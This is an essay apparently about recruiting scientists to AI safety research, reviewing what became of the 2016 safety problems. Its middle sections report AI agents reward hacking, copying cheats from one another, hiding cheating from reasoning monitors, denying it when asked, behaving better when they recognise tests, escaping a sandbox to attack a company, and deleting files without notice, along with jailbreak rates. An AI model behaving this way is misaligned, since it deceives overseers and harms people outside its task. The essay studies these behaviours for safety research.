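A coding assistant that hacks its reward is an expensive nuisance. The best reason to think reward hacking matters for catastrophic risk is that a model rewarded for cheating during training may also learn to misbehave in other ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes a 2025 study in which Anthropic trained language models on coding tasks from its own production training. Models that discovered how to cheat on these tasks went on to misbehave on unrelated ones.

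Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because nobody trained the models to misbehave more widely. In an earlier experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and in conversations unrelated to code it sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. Betley's team had deliberately trained the model on bad examples, whereas the wider misbehaviour in Anthropic's study grew out of rewards for passing tests, which is much closer to how companies normally train models.

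Golechha and colleagues at UK AISI looked for the same effect outside a company's production training and found some of it, as their title suggests. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that a second Anthropic study, from August 2026, also found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

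"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mostly treated a hacked reward as a failure confined to one task. If cheating spreads to other behaviour, a careless test on a programming exercise could affect how a model acts later, when it has access to something important. Someone who improved such tests for purely commercial reasons would then also help reduce catastrophic risk.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

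Agents can also pick up cheating from one another without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. It could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the test, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the test, which its instructions forbade.

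In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The effect varied a lot between models. After seeing one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, up from 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra 58%, up from 17%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, since another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did.

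An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns that the system tolerates cheating and how to cheat, and both seem to matter. When Vaid told lone agents only that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do it. But when the file included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%.

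Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and put one persistent cheater in each network. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours. By the last round, 30% of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% in networks where the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

These percentages are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because Vaid gave them a problem that they could pass only by breaking a rule. Cheating also didn't always carry over to a second problem. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty file), but in the large networks all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on a second problem.

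Something similar has happened outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs, one of which found a way to redefine the symbols in a theorem so that it became trivially true. The platform added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is more cautious about how strongly such behaviour spreads. In one incident, agents probably found the message board where exploits were shared only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

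The most alarming case was in July 2026, when, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Like the boat, the agents were trying to get a better score, but they attacked a real company to do it. People who worry about losing control of AI have been describing scenarios like this for years.

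### Do the newest models cheat less?

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of a security company's tests on AI models, lists reward hacking under "loss of control", one of its four catastrophic risks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Some of the results, from Gray Swan and InternetUA, were:

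| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, and cheating rates differed by a factor of eight among models from one company. So capable models don't have to cheat at these rates, and developers can evidently do a great deal to reduce cheating.

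A low rate of cheating is reassuring only if the test catches the cheats that remain. Vaid recounts a 2025 experiment in which Bowen Baker and colleagues had a monitor read a model's written reasoning to detect cheating. This worked well until they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the models kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it. This is quite close to what Amodei and colleagues feared in 2016, that a capable system would recognise a trip wire and cheat somewhere else.

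Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models UK AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. UK AISI counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. An automated monitor looks for this in the full record of the model's reasoning and actions, and UK AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheats. For somebody worried about catastrophe, the denials are probably more important than the cheating itself, because a system that cheats is much easier to correct if it admits it.

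### Scalable oversight

In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues tested the 2016 idea of a system that learns to predict a reward it seldom sees. People compared pairs of short video clips of an agent. A program learned from these comparisons to predict which clip people would prefer, and the agent trained on its predictions. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did.

Companies later used the same approach to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT, which makes it one of the most influential ideas to come out of safety research. It is hard to say whether it made catastrophe less likely, because it made models better at following instructions but also much more profitable, which gave companies more reason to build bigger ones.

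The harder problem is supervising work that people cannot check themselves. One answer is to have another AI system check it, which Vaid tested on a small scale. An AI reviewer read the agents' code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. With so few cases, the true rate of missed cheats could plausibly be as high as 3%. Even at 1 in 172, about 5,800 of a million cheats would get through. Critch makes a related point about how reliable a safeguard must be when there are a million chances of disaster.

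The reviewer's rejections also didn't stop the cheating. The rejected code stayed in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated anyway. The reviewer had a fairly easy job, checking answers to small programming problems for violations of a known rule. Theorists working on debate want to know what happens when the judge can't follow the work at all, which a test like this can't measure.

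So far, ordinary oversight seems to catch many problems when people use it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which agents overstepped their instructions or deceived people. In 25 of them the agent did both, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. That requires somebody to review the logs, just as somebody had to review the recordings of Uber's test drivers.

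It may also get harder to learn much from models' written reasoning. A monitor that reads it can't catch a plan the model never writes down, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful to monitors than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

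### Side effects and safe exploration

Research on side effects made real progress on how to penalise a broken vase more heavily than a moved chair. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, who had reviewed the 2016 paper and was by then at DeepMind, proposed with colleagues to penalise a robot for making states of the world unreachable. Let $R(a, s)$ be 1 if the robot can get from state $a$ to state $s$ and 0 if it can't. Compare the current state $s_t$ with the state $s'_t$ that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing. The penalty is

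$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t, s) - R(s_t, s),\, 0\big),$$

where $S$ is the set of all possible states.

If the vase can be intact or broken and a chair can stand in four places, there are eight possible states. If the robot moves the chair, it can still reach all eight, so the penalty is 0. If it breaks the vase, it can never again reach the four states with an intact vase, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5, even though nobody specified that vases matter more than chairs.

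Krakovna and colleagues tested this in small simulated grids, where a computer can list every state. It is hard to see how anyone could do that for a company's computer network, where agents now break things. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, as Faisal describes it, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without telling anybody. As with the vase, the damage was a side effect of the task. A language model can predict that people dislike losing their files without being given a formula. The difficulty now is getting it to check before it deletes something.

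*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gives a rough idea of how familiar such complaints have become. It collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, sorted by a language model. Destructive actions appear in 622 of the reports (17.2%), reward hacking in 217 (6.0%) and excessive exploration in 84 (2.3%). The model rated 121 incidents as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. These figures can't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody has verified the reports and people are much more likely to post about a deleted database than about a session in which nothing went wrong.

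Safe exploration followed a similar path. In 2019 Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated rooms in which robots had to reach a goal while keeping contact with hazards below a fixed limit. Language model agents do much of their trial and error inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, so their safety depends largely on whether the sandbox contains them. When OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, they were exploring unsafely as well as reward hacking.

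*Alignment*, the web page of Anthropic's alignment team, lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions Claude took during tests and internal use. A more capable agent with more access could do serious harm through such actions, so both problems look relevant to loss of control, though the early methods for solving them look much less relevant.

### Distributional shift and the small-perturbation years

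Distributional shift attracted by far the most research of the five problems if one includes adversarial robustness, where an attacker chooses the unfamiliar inputs. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for people to notice could make a network mislabel a picture. In a famous example from the following year, a network was 58% confident that a photograph showed a panda, but 99% confident that it showed a gibbon after researchers added a faint pattern of noise.

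Researchers soon settled on a precise version of the problem. The attacker may change each pixel of an image $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$, and the defender looks for model settings $\theta$ that do well against the worst such change $\delta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $L$ measures how wrong the model's answer $f_\theta(x+\delta)$ is when the correct label is $y$. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a model on worst-case images. On a standard set of small photographs, it was right 87% of the time normally and 46% under attack, which was impressive then.

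Many later defences failed when researchers seriously tried to break them. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine that a leading conference had accepted in 2018. Seven relied mainly on making it hard for standard attacks to find which way to change the input, and they broke six of those completely and one partly.

Justin Gilmer and colleagues raised a more basic objection the same year. They looked for realistic situations in which an attacker would have to keep the changes too small to notice, and found few. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. The formula had given researchers an agreed score to improve, and thousands of papers followed, but it assumed an attacker who would make only tiny changes even when easier attacks were available.

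In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Javier Rando, Carlini and colleagues reviewed a decade of this work. They found that progress had been slow even on the toy problem of small perturbations. They thought language models made the problem harder, because people can agree on whether an image shows a panda or a gibbon, but no formula determines whether an answer is harmful, and an attacker can type anything. They warned that another decade of research might also fail to produce meaningful progress.

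Yet the underlying problem now bears directly on catastrophic risk, because companies rely on safeguards to stop people from using models to make weapons. Inputs that get past these safeguards are called jailbreaks. In a month-long public contest with UK AISI, Gray Swan (2025) recorded 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models misbehave, of which 62,000 succeeded, about one in 29. On Gray Swan's current test of chemical weapons safeguards, a single jailbreak attempt has a 1.4% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of getting past Gemini 4 Neon. At 1.4%, someone making 100 independent attempts would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once, though the company might well notice and block them first.

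Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that searches for jailbreaks in the company's biological weapons safeguards. The company wanted the system to find at least as much as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, and declared that goal met in October 2026. The researchers who spent years breaking one another's image classifiers had developed much the same habit of attacking a defence as hard as possible before trusting it, and that habit may have been more useful than most of the defences.

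Distributional shift also matters without an attacker, because it can make test results misleading. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a pattern in its internal activity that corresponded to awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The physicist's error bound, which assumes that a network behaves the same in a test as in use, would have been badly wrong for this model.

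### Interpretability, and research driven by curiosity

Interpretability was not one of the five problems named in 2016, but recruiters often offer it to scientists because neural networks are fascinating to study. For years, its most ambitious researchers wanted to reverse-engineer whole networks, but two of the best-known teams have now moved away from that goal.

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why they had changed direction. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks meant to express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few recognisable features. Researchers judged them largely by how accurately they reconstructed the original activity from those features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how good a score had to be for an autoencoder to be useful.

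The team learned more when it tried to use the tool. It had predicted that a detector built from these features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. Nanda and colleagues now recommend choosing a "proxy task", a measurable task where success would convince them that they had made progress toward the real goal. One example is reducing a model's awareness of tests. They still see a place for curiosity but warn that intellectually satisfying work isn't necessarily important.

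Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey writes that it used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models have done things nobody wanted, such as attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. The team still does some basic science on how models think and generalise.

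One newer tool lets researchers read a model's internal activity without explaining every part of it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so researchers have to check the descriptions against other evidence.

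These changes should worry a recruiter who tells the physicist to follow her curiosity and assumes the results will be useful. Both teams had excellent researchers who cared about AI risk, worked closely with the models and still decided much of their effort should go elsewhere. A physicist working alone on a small network would have even less evidence of whether she was making useful progress.

But the teams' decisions don't show that the older goal was a mistake. Nanda and colleagues say they aren't calling for ambitious reverse-engineering to stop. One reader replied that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's work would change the world, and that asking researchers to justify everything by its impact steers them away from important discoveries. Another answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. A third pointed out that scientific curiosity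 had also driven much of the AI progress that people now worry about.

Some researchers remain optimistic about fully understanding neural networks. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread early evidence that networks tangle unrelated concepts together. In the image model researchers studied first, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary design improvements, with no change to the model's size or training data, at least 99% of them did. If Cammarata is right, the large teams may have turned away from full understanding just as it was getting easier to achieve.

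The change of priorities may strengthen the case for recruiting outsiders to this work. A university physicist can't easily investigate Claude's internal reasoning during an incident last week, but she can spend five years on a theory of small networks that a company would want only if it took 18 months or less. By Critch's standard of neglect, her problem is now a better choice than it was. Whether her work will help prevent a catastrophe is still unknown.

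### Where the 2016 hope held up

Reward hacking seems to support Amodei's hope best. People could study it in a boat game, and the same failure later appeared in the most capable models, which learned worse behavior from it. Scalable oversight also supports the hope, since UK AISI, Anthropic and others now depend on monitors whose weaknesses researchers are still finding. Both problems became more important as models improved, which Amodei and colleagues had predicted.

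Adversarial robustness is the clearest case of drift. The problem was relevant all along, but most of the papers concerned a version that few real attackers would face. Researchers had a clean definition and a score they could improve, so the field could drift without anyone relabeling old work or losing interest in safety. Recruiters look for the same two features in a newcomer's first problem. Side effects and safe exploration drifted less. Early researchers chose sensible simplifications, since in 2018 it was reasonable to expect that dangerous agents would need a formula for the value of objects such as vases, but then the technology changed.

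Even for reward hacking, not every paper on the problem bears on catastrophic risk. Customers hate assistants that fake their results, and the lowest rates in Gray Swan's table suggest that some companies are already dealing with the obvious forms of cheating. A new recruit who lowers a model's cheating rate from 4% to 3% on a public benchmark may be doing work that a company would have done within months. Finding out whether cheating has become rarer or just better hidden would matter much more for catastrophic risk, and a company's customers may never think to ask for it.

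## Do recruits need to believe in the danger, and should they be told of it?

If the physicist proves her error bound, the proof is just as good whether or not she worries about extinction, and other people can check it without knowing what she believes. The theorems about debate would also hold if everyone who proved them thought AI was harmless. So someone indifferent to the danger can solve a well-specified problem if she has the skill and some other reason to work on it, such as curiosity or a grant.

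Choosing a problem is different. When the physicist finishes a proof, she has to decide what to prove next, and while working on it she makes dozens of smaller decisions about which assumptions to keep and which cases to test. Nobody can tell from the proof whether those decisions were good ones for preventing a catastrophe. Vael Gates, who interviewed the 97 AI researchers, called it an important crux whether people in alignment need an outlook centred on the risk. If they do, a problem-first letter could recruit excellent scientists and still achieve very little.

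### When the problem itself is wrong

Suppose the page enclosed with the letter tells the physicist to assume that the network behaves the same in use as in testing. She has no reason to object, since magnets don't behave differently when they are being tested, but the assumption fails for models that recognise tests, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The recruiter evidently missed the mistake, so somebody else has to notice it.

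To notice it, she has to know what the bound is for and what a dangerous model might do, but she doesn't have to think such a model is likely. A consultant hired to try to break into a bank's vault can do the job well without expecting a robbery, but she will test the wrong things if she thinks the bank is worried about fire.

Acting on what she notices is harder. Dropping the assumption may mean throwing away a year's work, or discovering that the problem needs mathematics she doesn't know and wouldn't enjoy. Someone who wants above all to prevent a catastrophe has a much stronger reason to accept that than someone who came for the renormalisation. Some alignment researchers make this point about people who love type theory, a branch of logic. Such a person may be delighted to hear that it could help with alignment, and then keep working on it long after the evidence suggests doing something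 else. Similarly, every researcher has to simplify problems, but one who mainly wants a result will tend to remove whatever is blocking it, even if that was the part that mattered.

This counts more heavily against indifferent recruits the more often the problems they receive are flawed. As an invented example, suppose alignment researchers hand out 100 problems, and 20 contain an assumption that makes the answer useless against a dangerous system. Worried researchers notice and repair half of the flawed problems, while indifferent ones repair a tenth. The worried group then produces 90 useful answers and the indifferent group 82, a small difference. If 80 of the problems are flawed, the worried group produces 60 useful answers and the indifferent group only 28.

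People who worry about the danger don't always question the problem either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. According to the review, many earlier studies assume that understanding these mechanisms leads directly to safer systems, an assumption that is "largely untested". Many researchers in the field came to it because of AI risk, but they still disagree about what the risk requires of them. Some are trying to monitor and steer models now, while others insist on a complete causal account.

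Believing in the danger does not give a recruit a problem to work on. A doctoral student in physics commented on *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth's criticism of researchers who work on easy problems instead of the ones that matter. The student wrote that AI was going to kill everyone and offered to be an underpaid assistant to anybody with a serious theoretical programme. The student had no research ideas and feared that the one training scheme they knew of would lead to the easy work Wentworth had criticised. A recruiter does not need to convince this student of the risk, but does need to describe a problem the student could work on.

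### What happened in France

Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, who has spent several years bringing French students into AI safety, makes the most direct claim that motivated recruits do better. When Wentworth proposed recruiting people with the abilities of physics postdocs, Ségerie replied that something similar had already failed. Around 2022, he organised a symposium on corrigibility, the problem of building AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. It was for International Mathematical Olympiad medallists and students at the École normale supérieure in Paris, a tiny university that has produced many great scientists.

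In Ségerie's experience, ability alone wasn't enough, and the people who succeeded in the field in the long run were the motivated ones. They had read Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning or come from effective altruism, they thought carefully, and they were willing to share their work online. Ségerie predicted that a room full of skilled physicists would contain few people who wanted to work on alignment, and that those few wouldn't do it well.

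Figures from Ségerie's organisation, EffiSciences, seem to support this. *Introducing EffiSciences AI Safety Unit*, by Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, covers roughly a year of its events. Two ten-day bootcamps for motivated people had 36 participants, of whom 16 (44%) became highly involved in AI safety. Two hackathons on distributional shift drew about 150 students, of whom 3 (2%) became highly involved. The hackathons were fairly close to problem-first recruitment, since students programmed solutions to a stated technical problem. Looking back, the organisers would have preferred a "thinkathon", where students would think hard about the risks instead of coding.

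Many things besides motivation could explain the gap between 44% and 2%. Bootcamp participants spent ten days together in a rented country house, with about seven hours of technical work a day at the start, and people who share an experience like that tend to stay in touch. One of the hackathons was remote and formed part of a course assignment, so some students may have taken part for the marks. The bootcamps' percentage was also about twenty times the hackathons', but they were only about twice as cost-effective. They cost about €900 per participant, or roughly €2,000 for each person who became highly involved, while the hackathons cost about €12,000 in all, or €4,000 for each such person.

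A more basic problem is that Dana and colleagues counted people as highly engaged if they had been "convinced by the problem" and were working on it, for instance by studying, writing blog posts or teaching. A student who thought the risk of extinction was nonsense but proved a useful theorem about distributional shift wouldn't obviously qualify. The figures therefore can't show whether such people do useful work. They are also the organisers' own estimates, made soon after the events, when nobody could have known much about the quality of anyone's research.

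Ségerie's symposium is even weaker evidence, because he gave no numbers. Everyone it targeted was exceptionally able, so differences in ability within the group probably couldn't have predicted much, just as height doesn't predict who will be the best player on a professional basketball team. They were also mostly students, whereas the physicist in our example already knows how to do research. Someone who had apparently worked with Ségerie replied that they had found no PhD students to work on alignment but hadn't tried to.

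Later results won't settle the question either. ML4Good, as the bootcamps are now called, receives 130 to 150 applications for a typical camp, interviews around 40 people and takes about 20. The interviewers care more about motivation and plans than about technical background. That may well be a sensible use of a small budget, but it means that almost nobody unmotivated gets in, so there is no unmotivated group to compare the other participants with.

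Part of the disagreement with Wentworth is also about which work is useful. Ségerie thinks that alignment theory has done far less to reduce the danger than proposed laws, companies' published safety policies and alarming demonstrations of what models can do. Someone with that view won't be impressed by even highly motivated physicists if they produce theory.

Still, Wentworth agrees with Ségerie to some extent about motivation. He explained in the comments that he wants physicists mainly for their large stock of applied mathematics, because people usually find an approach to a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they know. He thinks self-study could in principle supply most of the technical knowledge needed, but that when people fail to teach themselves, the most common reason is lack of motivation.

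But people can study a problem for years without fearing a catastrophe. Another commenter argued that alignment takes an unusual willingness to stay confused, and gave Darwin and Einstein as examples of scientists who went years without publishable results on their main question. Neither was trying to prevent a catastrophe. If recruiters need persistence, they could look for scientists who have already stuck with a difficult question, whatever their reason. This wouldn't ensure that recruits chose the right question, since a curious person may spend a decade on the wrong one.

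### Useful work by people who weren't recruited by the risk

Language researchers are the best evidence that people can do useful work without worrying about catastrophe. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe two communities that study the insides of language models. The older one grew out of natural language processing, the branch of computer science concerned with human language, and was publishing analyses of neural networks by 2016. The newer one consists largely of people who came from AI safety.

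The older community developed many of the methods that the newer one now uses. One is probing, in which researchers train a small program to predict something, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal activity. If the program succeeds, the activity contains that information. Other language researchers linked individual neurons to grammar, sentiment or bias, and often tested the link by altering the neuron's activity to see whether the output changed. They did this to learn how the models handled language.

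They also found out how such methods go wrong. Some probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model's representations, which suggested that the probes were learning the task themselves instead of revealing what the model had learned. Researchers responded with better baselines and simpler probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that newcomers from AI safety have since reinvented some of the methods, rediscovered some of the findings and repeated the same debates, partly because popular guides start the field's history in 2021 or 2022. A safety researcher who had read the older papers could have avoided several mistakes that concern about extinction, however strong, would not have prevented.

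Saphra comes from the older community, so this is one side's account, but Saphra and Wiegreffe do give the newer community credit. Researchers at Anthropic explained how pairs of a model's components work together to continue a repeated pattern, which went beyond anything the older community had done with single components. Saphra and Wiegreffe also sorted people by where they trained and whom they worked with, not by what they believed, so some of the language researchers may have been privately afraid of AI. The history still shows that a field can produce useful tools without being organised around the danger.

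Examples like these don't persuade everyone, because people disagree about what counts as alignment research. If it includes only work by worried people, or only work meant for superintelligent systems, then worried people do nearly all of it. A broader definition, covering whatever alignment researchers end up using, also includes probing and the theory of provers and verifiers behind debate, which complexity theorists worked out decades earlier for their own reasons. Although unworried researchers produced these results, it took people who cared about alignment to see how that theory could help and to choose which results to use.

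A field in which everybody is worried also has problems of its own. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a small community whose members fund, employ, befriend and sometimes date one another. It quotes researchers who compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with the attempts to teach apes language some 50 years ago. They fear that people who already expect AI systems to go rogue will read too much into ambiguous behaviour, as the ape researchers may have done with signing chimpanzees. They still want scientists to study scheming. A sceptical recruit would be useful here, because she would ask what else could explain the result. (She might be too quick to accept a harmless explanation, so a team would do best with both kinds of people.)

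On this evidence, recruits don't need to believe that catastrophe is likely, and it helps a field to have some who don't. But they need to understand what worries those who do, or they can't tell when a problem is no longer relevant to that concern. This is a reason to tell them about the danger, whether or not withholding it would be dishonest.

### Where does tact become deception?

A recruiter can leave catastrophe out of the first letter without lying. But suppose the physicist writes back to ask what the bound is for. If the recruiter, who is funded to prevent a loss of control over AI, answers, "We only care about hospitals," that is false. If the recruiter instead says, "Hospitals are starting to use these networks," every word is true, but the recruiter knows the physicist will conclude that hospitals are the reason for the letter. Most people would call that misleading, and the physicist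 would be right to feel deceived.

It is different to open with the network and explain the worry about control when the scientist asks, or before she commits to anything. A church that offers free English lessons doesn't deceive anyone by teaching verbs in the first hour. But students who learn in the sixth week that the lessons exist to convert them may be angry, even if their English has improved. The church could have avoided this by stating its purpose on a sign at the door.

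The comparison with a church has some basis. Saphra told Transformer that, until recently, academics regarded people worried about existential risk with the suspicion one has of somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion". Leaving the worry out of a letter might avoid that suspicion at first, but the omission would confirm it as soon as the physicist looked up the recruiter's employer.

### Agreeable words for a contested claim

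A recruiter's choice of label can also mislead people. The 2016 list of problems put no limit on how large an accident could be. Someone in the effective altruism movement later proposed that the whole field say "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk". A car crash, a racist sentencing program and a superintelligence with a badly written objective would all be accidents of different sizes. Sceptics could then agree that accidents were worth preventing and disagree only about how large they might get. The term would also make clear that nobody was predicting malevolent robots.

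Critics replied that this agreement might be an illusion. A researcher who says in a survey that preventing AI accidents is important may have self-driving cars in mind. One critic called the proposal a motte-and-bailey, in which someone defends a modest claim and then acts as though everyone had accepted a much bolder one. Here the modest claim was that we should prevent accidents, and the bolder one was that we should prepare for superintelligence. The critic expected the proposal to sound less strange to people, but only by confusing the two claims.

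Another objection was that "accident" gives the wrong idea of the danger. An accident sounds like a single lapse in a system that otherwise works, whereas many people fear a system that does harm while operating normally and successfully.

The sceptic and the recruiter can honestly share the word "accident" if each knows how much the other takes it to cover. One supporter of the change suggested saying "global catastrophic AI accidents" where that is what people mean, which makes the scale clear but would presumably bring back the funny looks. A recruiter who prefers the short form can test it by asking whether the sceptic would still agree after hearing the long one. If she wouldn't, she has agreed to something other than what the recruiter means.

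### A reason that researchers can give in public

Some researchers who already believe in the danger still need a different way to describe it. In *Reframing the AI Risk*, a 2022 forum post, Thane Ruthenis observed that a fair number of AI researchers accepted the danger in private but couldn't act on it publicly without looking foolish. Ruthenis wanted a description that was true, made people safer, and helped researchers' reputations instead of harming them.

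The post's candidate was software integrity. Like a lot of modern software, AI models are so complicated that nobody fully understands them. Most people would agree that it is mad to let a program run a power grid when nobody has audited it or can fix its bugs. A researcher could say this to a head of department without embarrassment, and it is a good argument for interpretability. Ruthenis suggested that once this language had become respectable, people could extend it in stages to models that act like agents.

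It seems honest enough for a researcher who is already worried to give her colleagues whichever of her true reasons they will take seriously, as people often do in grant applications. The plan to extend the argument in stages is harder to defend. It relies on people accepting the first step partly because they can't see where the next ones lead. If they later realise that someone planned the steps in advance, they may distrust the first one too, even though it was sound.

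A commenter predicted that machine learning researchers would notice and conclude that the people worried about AGI were "getting sneaky and using euphemisms now". The commenter also thought the benefits of avoiding the term AGI would shrink anyway, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI were already using it quite openly. Four years later, that prediction looks right.

Another reply was that talk of bugs is dangerously misleading. A bug is a departure from what the programmer meant, so the word implies that developers know what they want and only need to program it more carefully. But developers don't write a modern AI model line by line. They train it by a process they don't fully understand or control, and often they can't state what they want. So a label that makes the subject sound respectable can also lead recruits to the wrong problems. A physicist who thought of alignment as debugging,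 for example, might check that a model meets its specification and never ask whether the specification was any good.

### The case for saying it openly

Critch and Krueger (2020) named the danger in their title, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They wrote that no technical research agenda they knew of discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. One explanation they gave was that most relevant work also helps with smaller problems, which authors find more concrete to write about, and they cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as one example. If every author makes this reasonable choice, a field can end up with almost no writing about a danger that many of its members fear.

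For each of 29 research directions, ARCHES describes a scenario that shows why the direction might matter for human survival, points to existing work, and considers how progress could do harm. Critch and Krueger call the overlap with present-day safety and ethics "a feature, not a bug", because it lets people collaborate. They also say that their main goal isn't to argue that an AI catastrophe is likely or that preventing one should come before everything else. So a recruiter can be open about the purpose of research without first convincing recruits that a catastrophe is likely.

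Telling recruits about the danger can also help them ask better questions. Critch and Krueger warn that a technique that works on present systems but fails on more powerful ones could give people a false sense of security, and they regard the question of which techniques will carry over as an important source of research problems. A physicist who had heard only about hospitals would have no reason to ask that question.

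ARCHES is limited as a guide to recruitment because Critch and Krueger wrote it mainly for AI researchers who already had some interest in existential safety. They mention that science fiction and sensational press coverage had put some academics off the subject, but they don't say whether a document like theirs would attract sceptics or drive them away.

In a July 2022 memo, a program officer at Open Philanthropy argued for more openness in recruitment. The officer wanted people recruiting for work on existential risk to talk more about that risk and less about effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. The officer reasoned that many people dislike abstract philosophy but don't want themselves or their families to die, and that recruiters were making these people accept a theory they didn't need. The officer also felt "a bit dicey" about introducing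 newcomers to a broad philosophy of doing good while expecting them to end up working on one particular danger.

The officer was comparing existential risk with effective altruism as an opening subject, not with technical problems, so the memo isn't an argument against problem-first recruitment. The officer noted that people with no interest in effective altruism do much of the valuable work in global health and animal welfare, and expected the same to be possible here. That reasoning could extend further. If recruits don't need to believe in longtermism, perhaps they don't need to believe in existential risk either.

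But the two omissions have different effects. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe but rejects longtermism still shares the recruiter's goal, and will drop research that doesn't serve it. Someone who has heard only about an error bound doesn't share that goal and may not know that anyone has it. The officer conceded that relatively few people working full-time on these risks had come in through existential risk alone, although this seemed less true by the time the memo became public in 2023.

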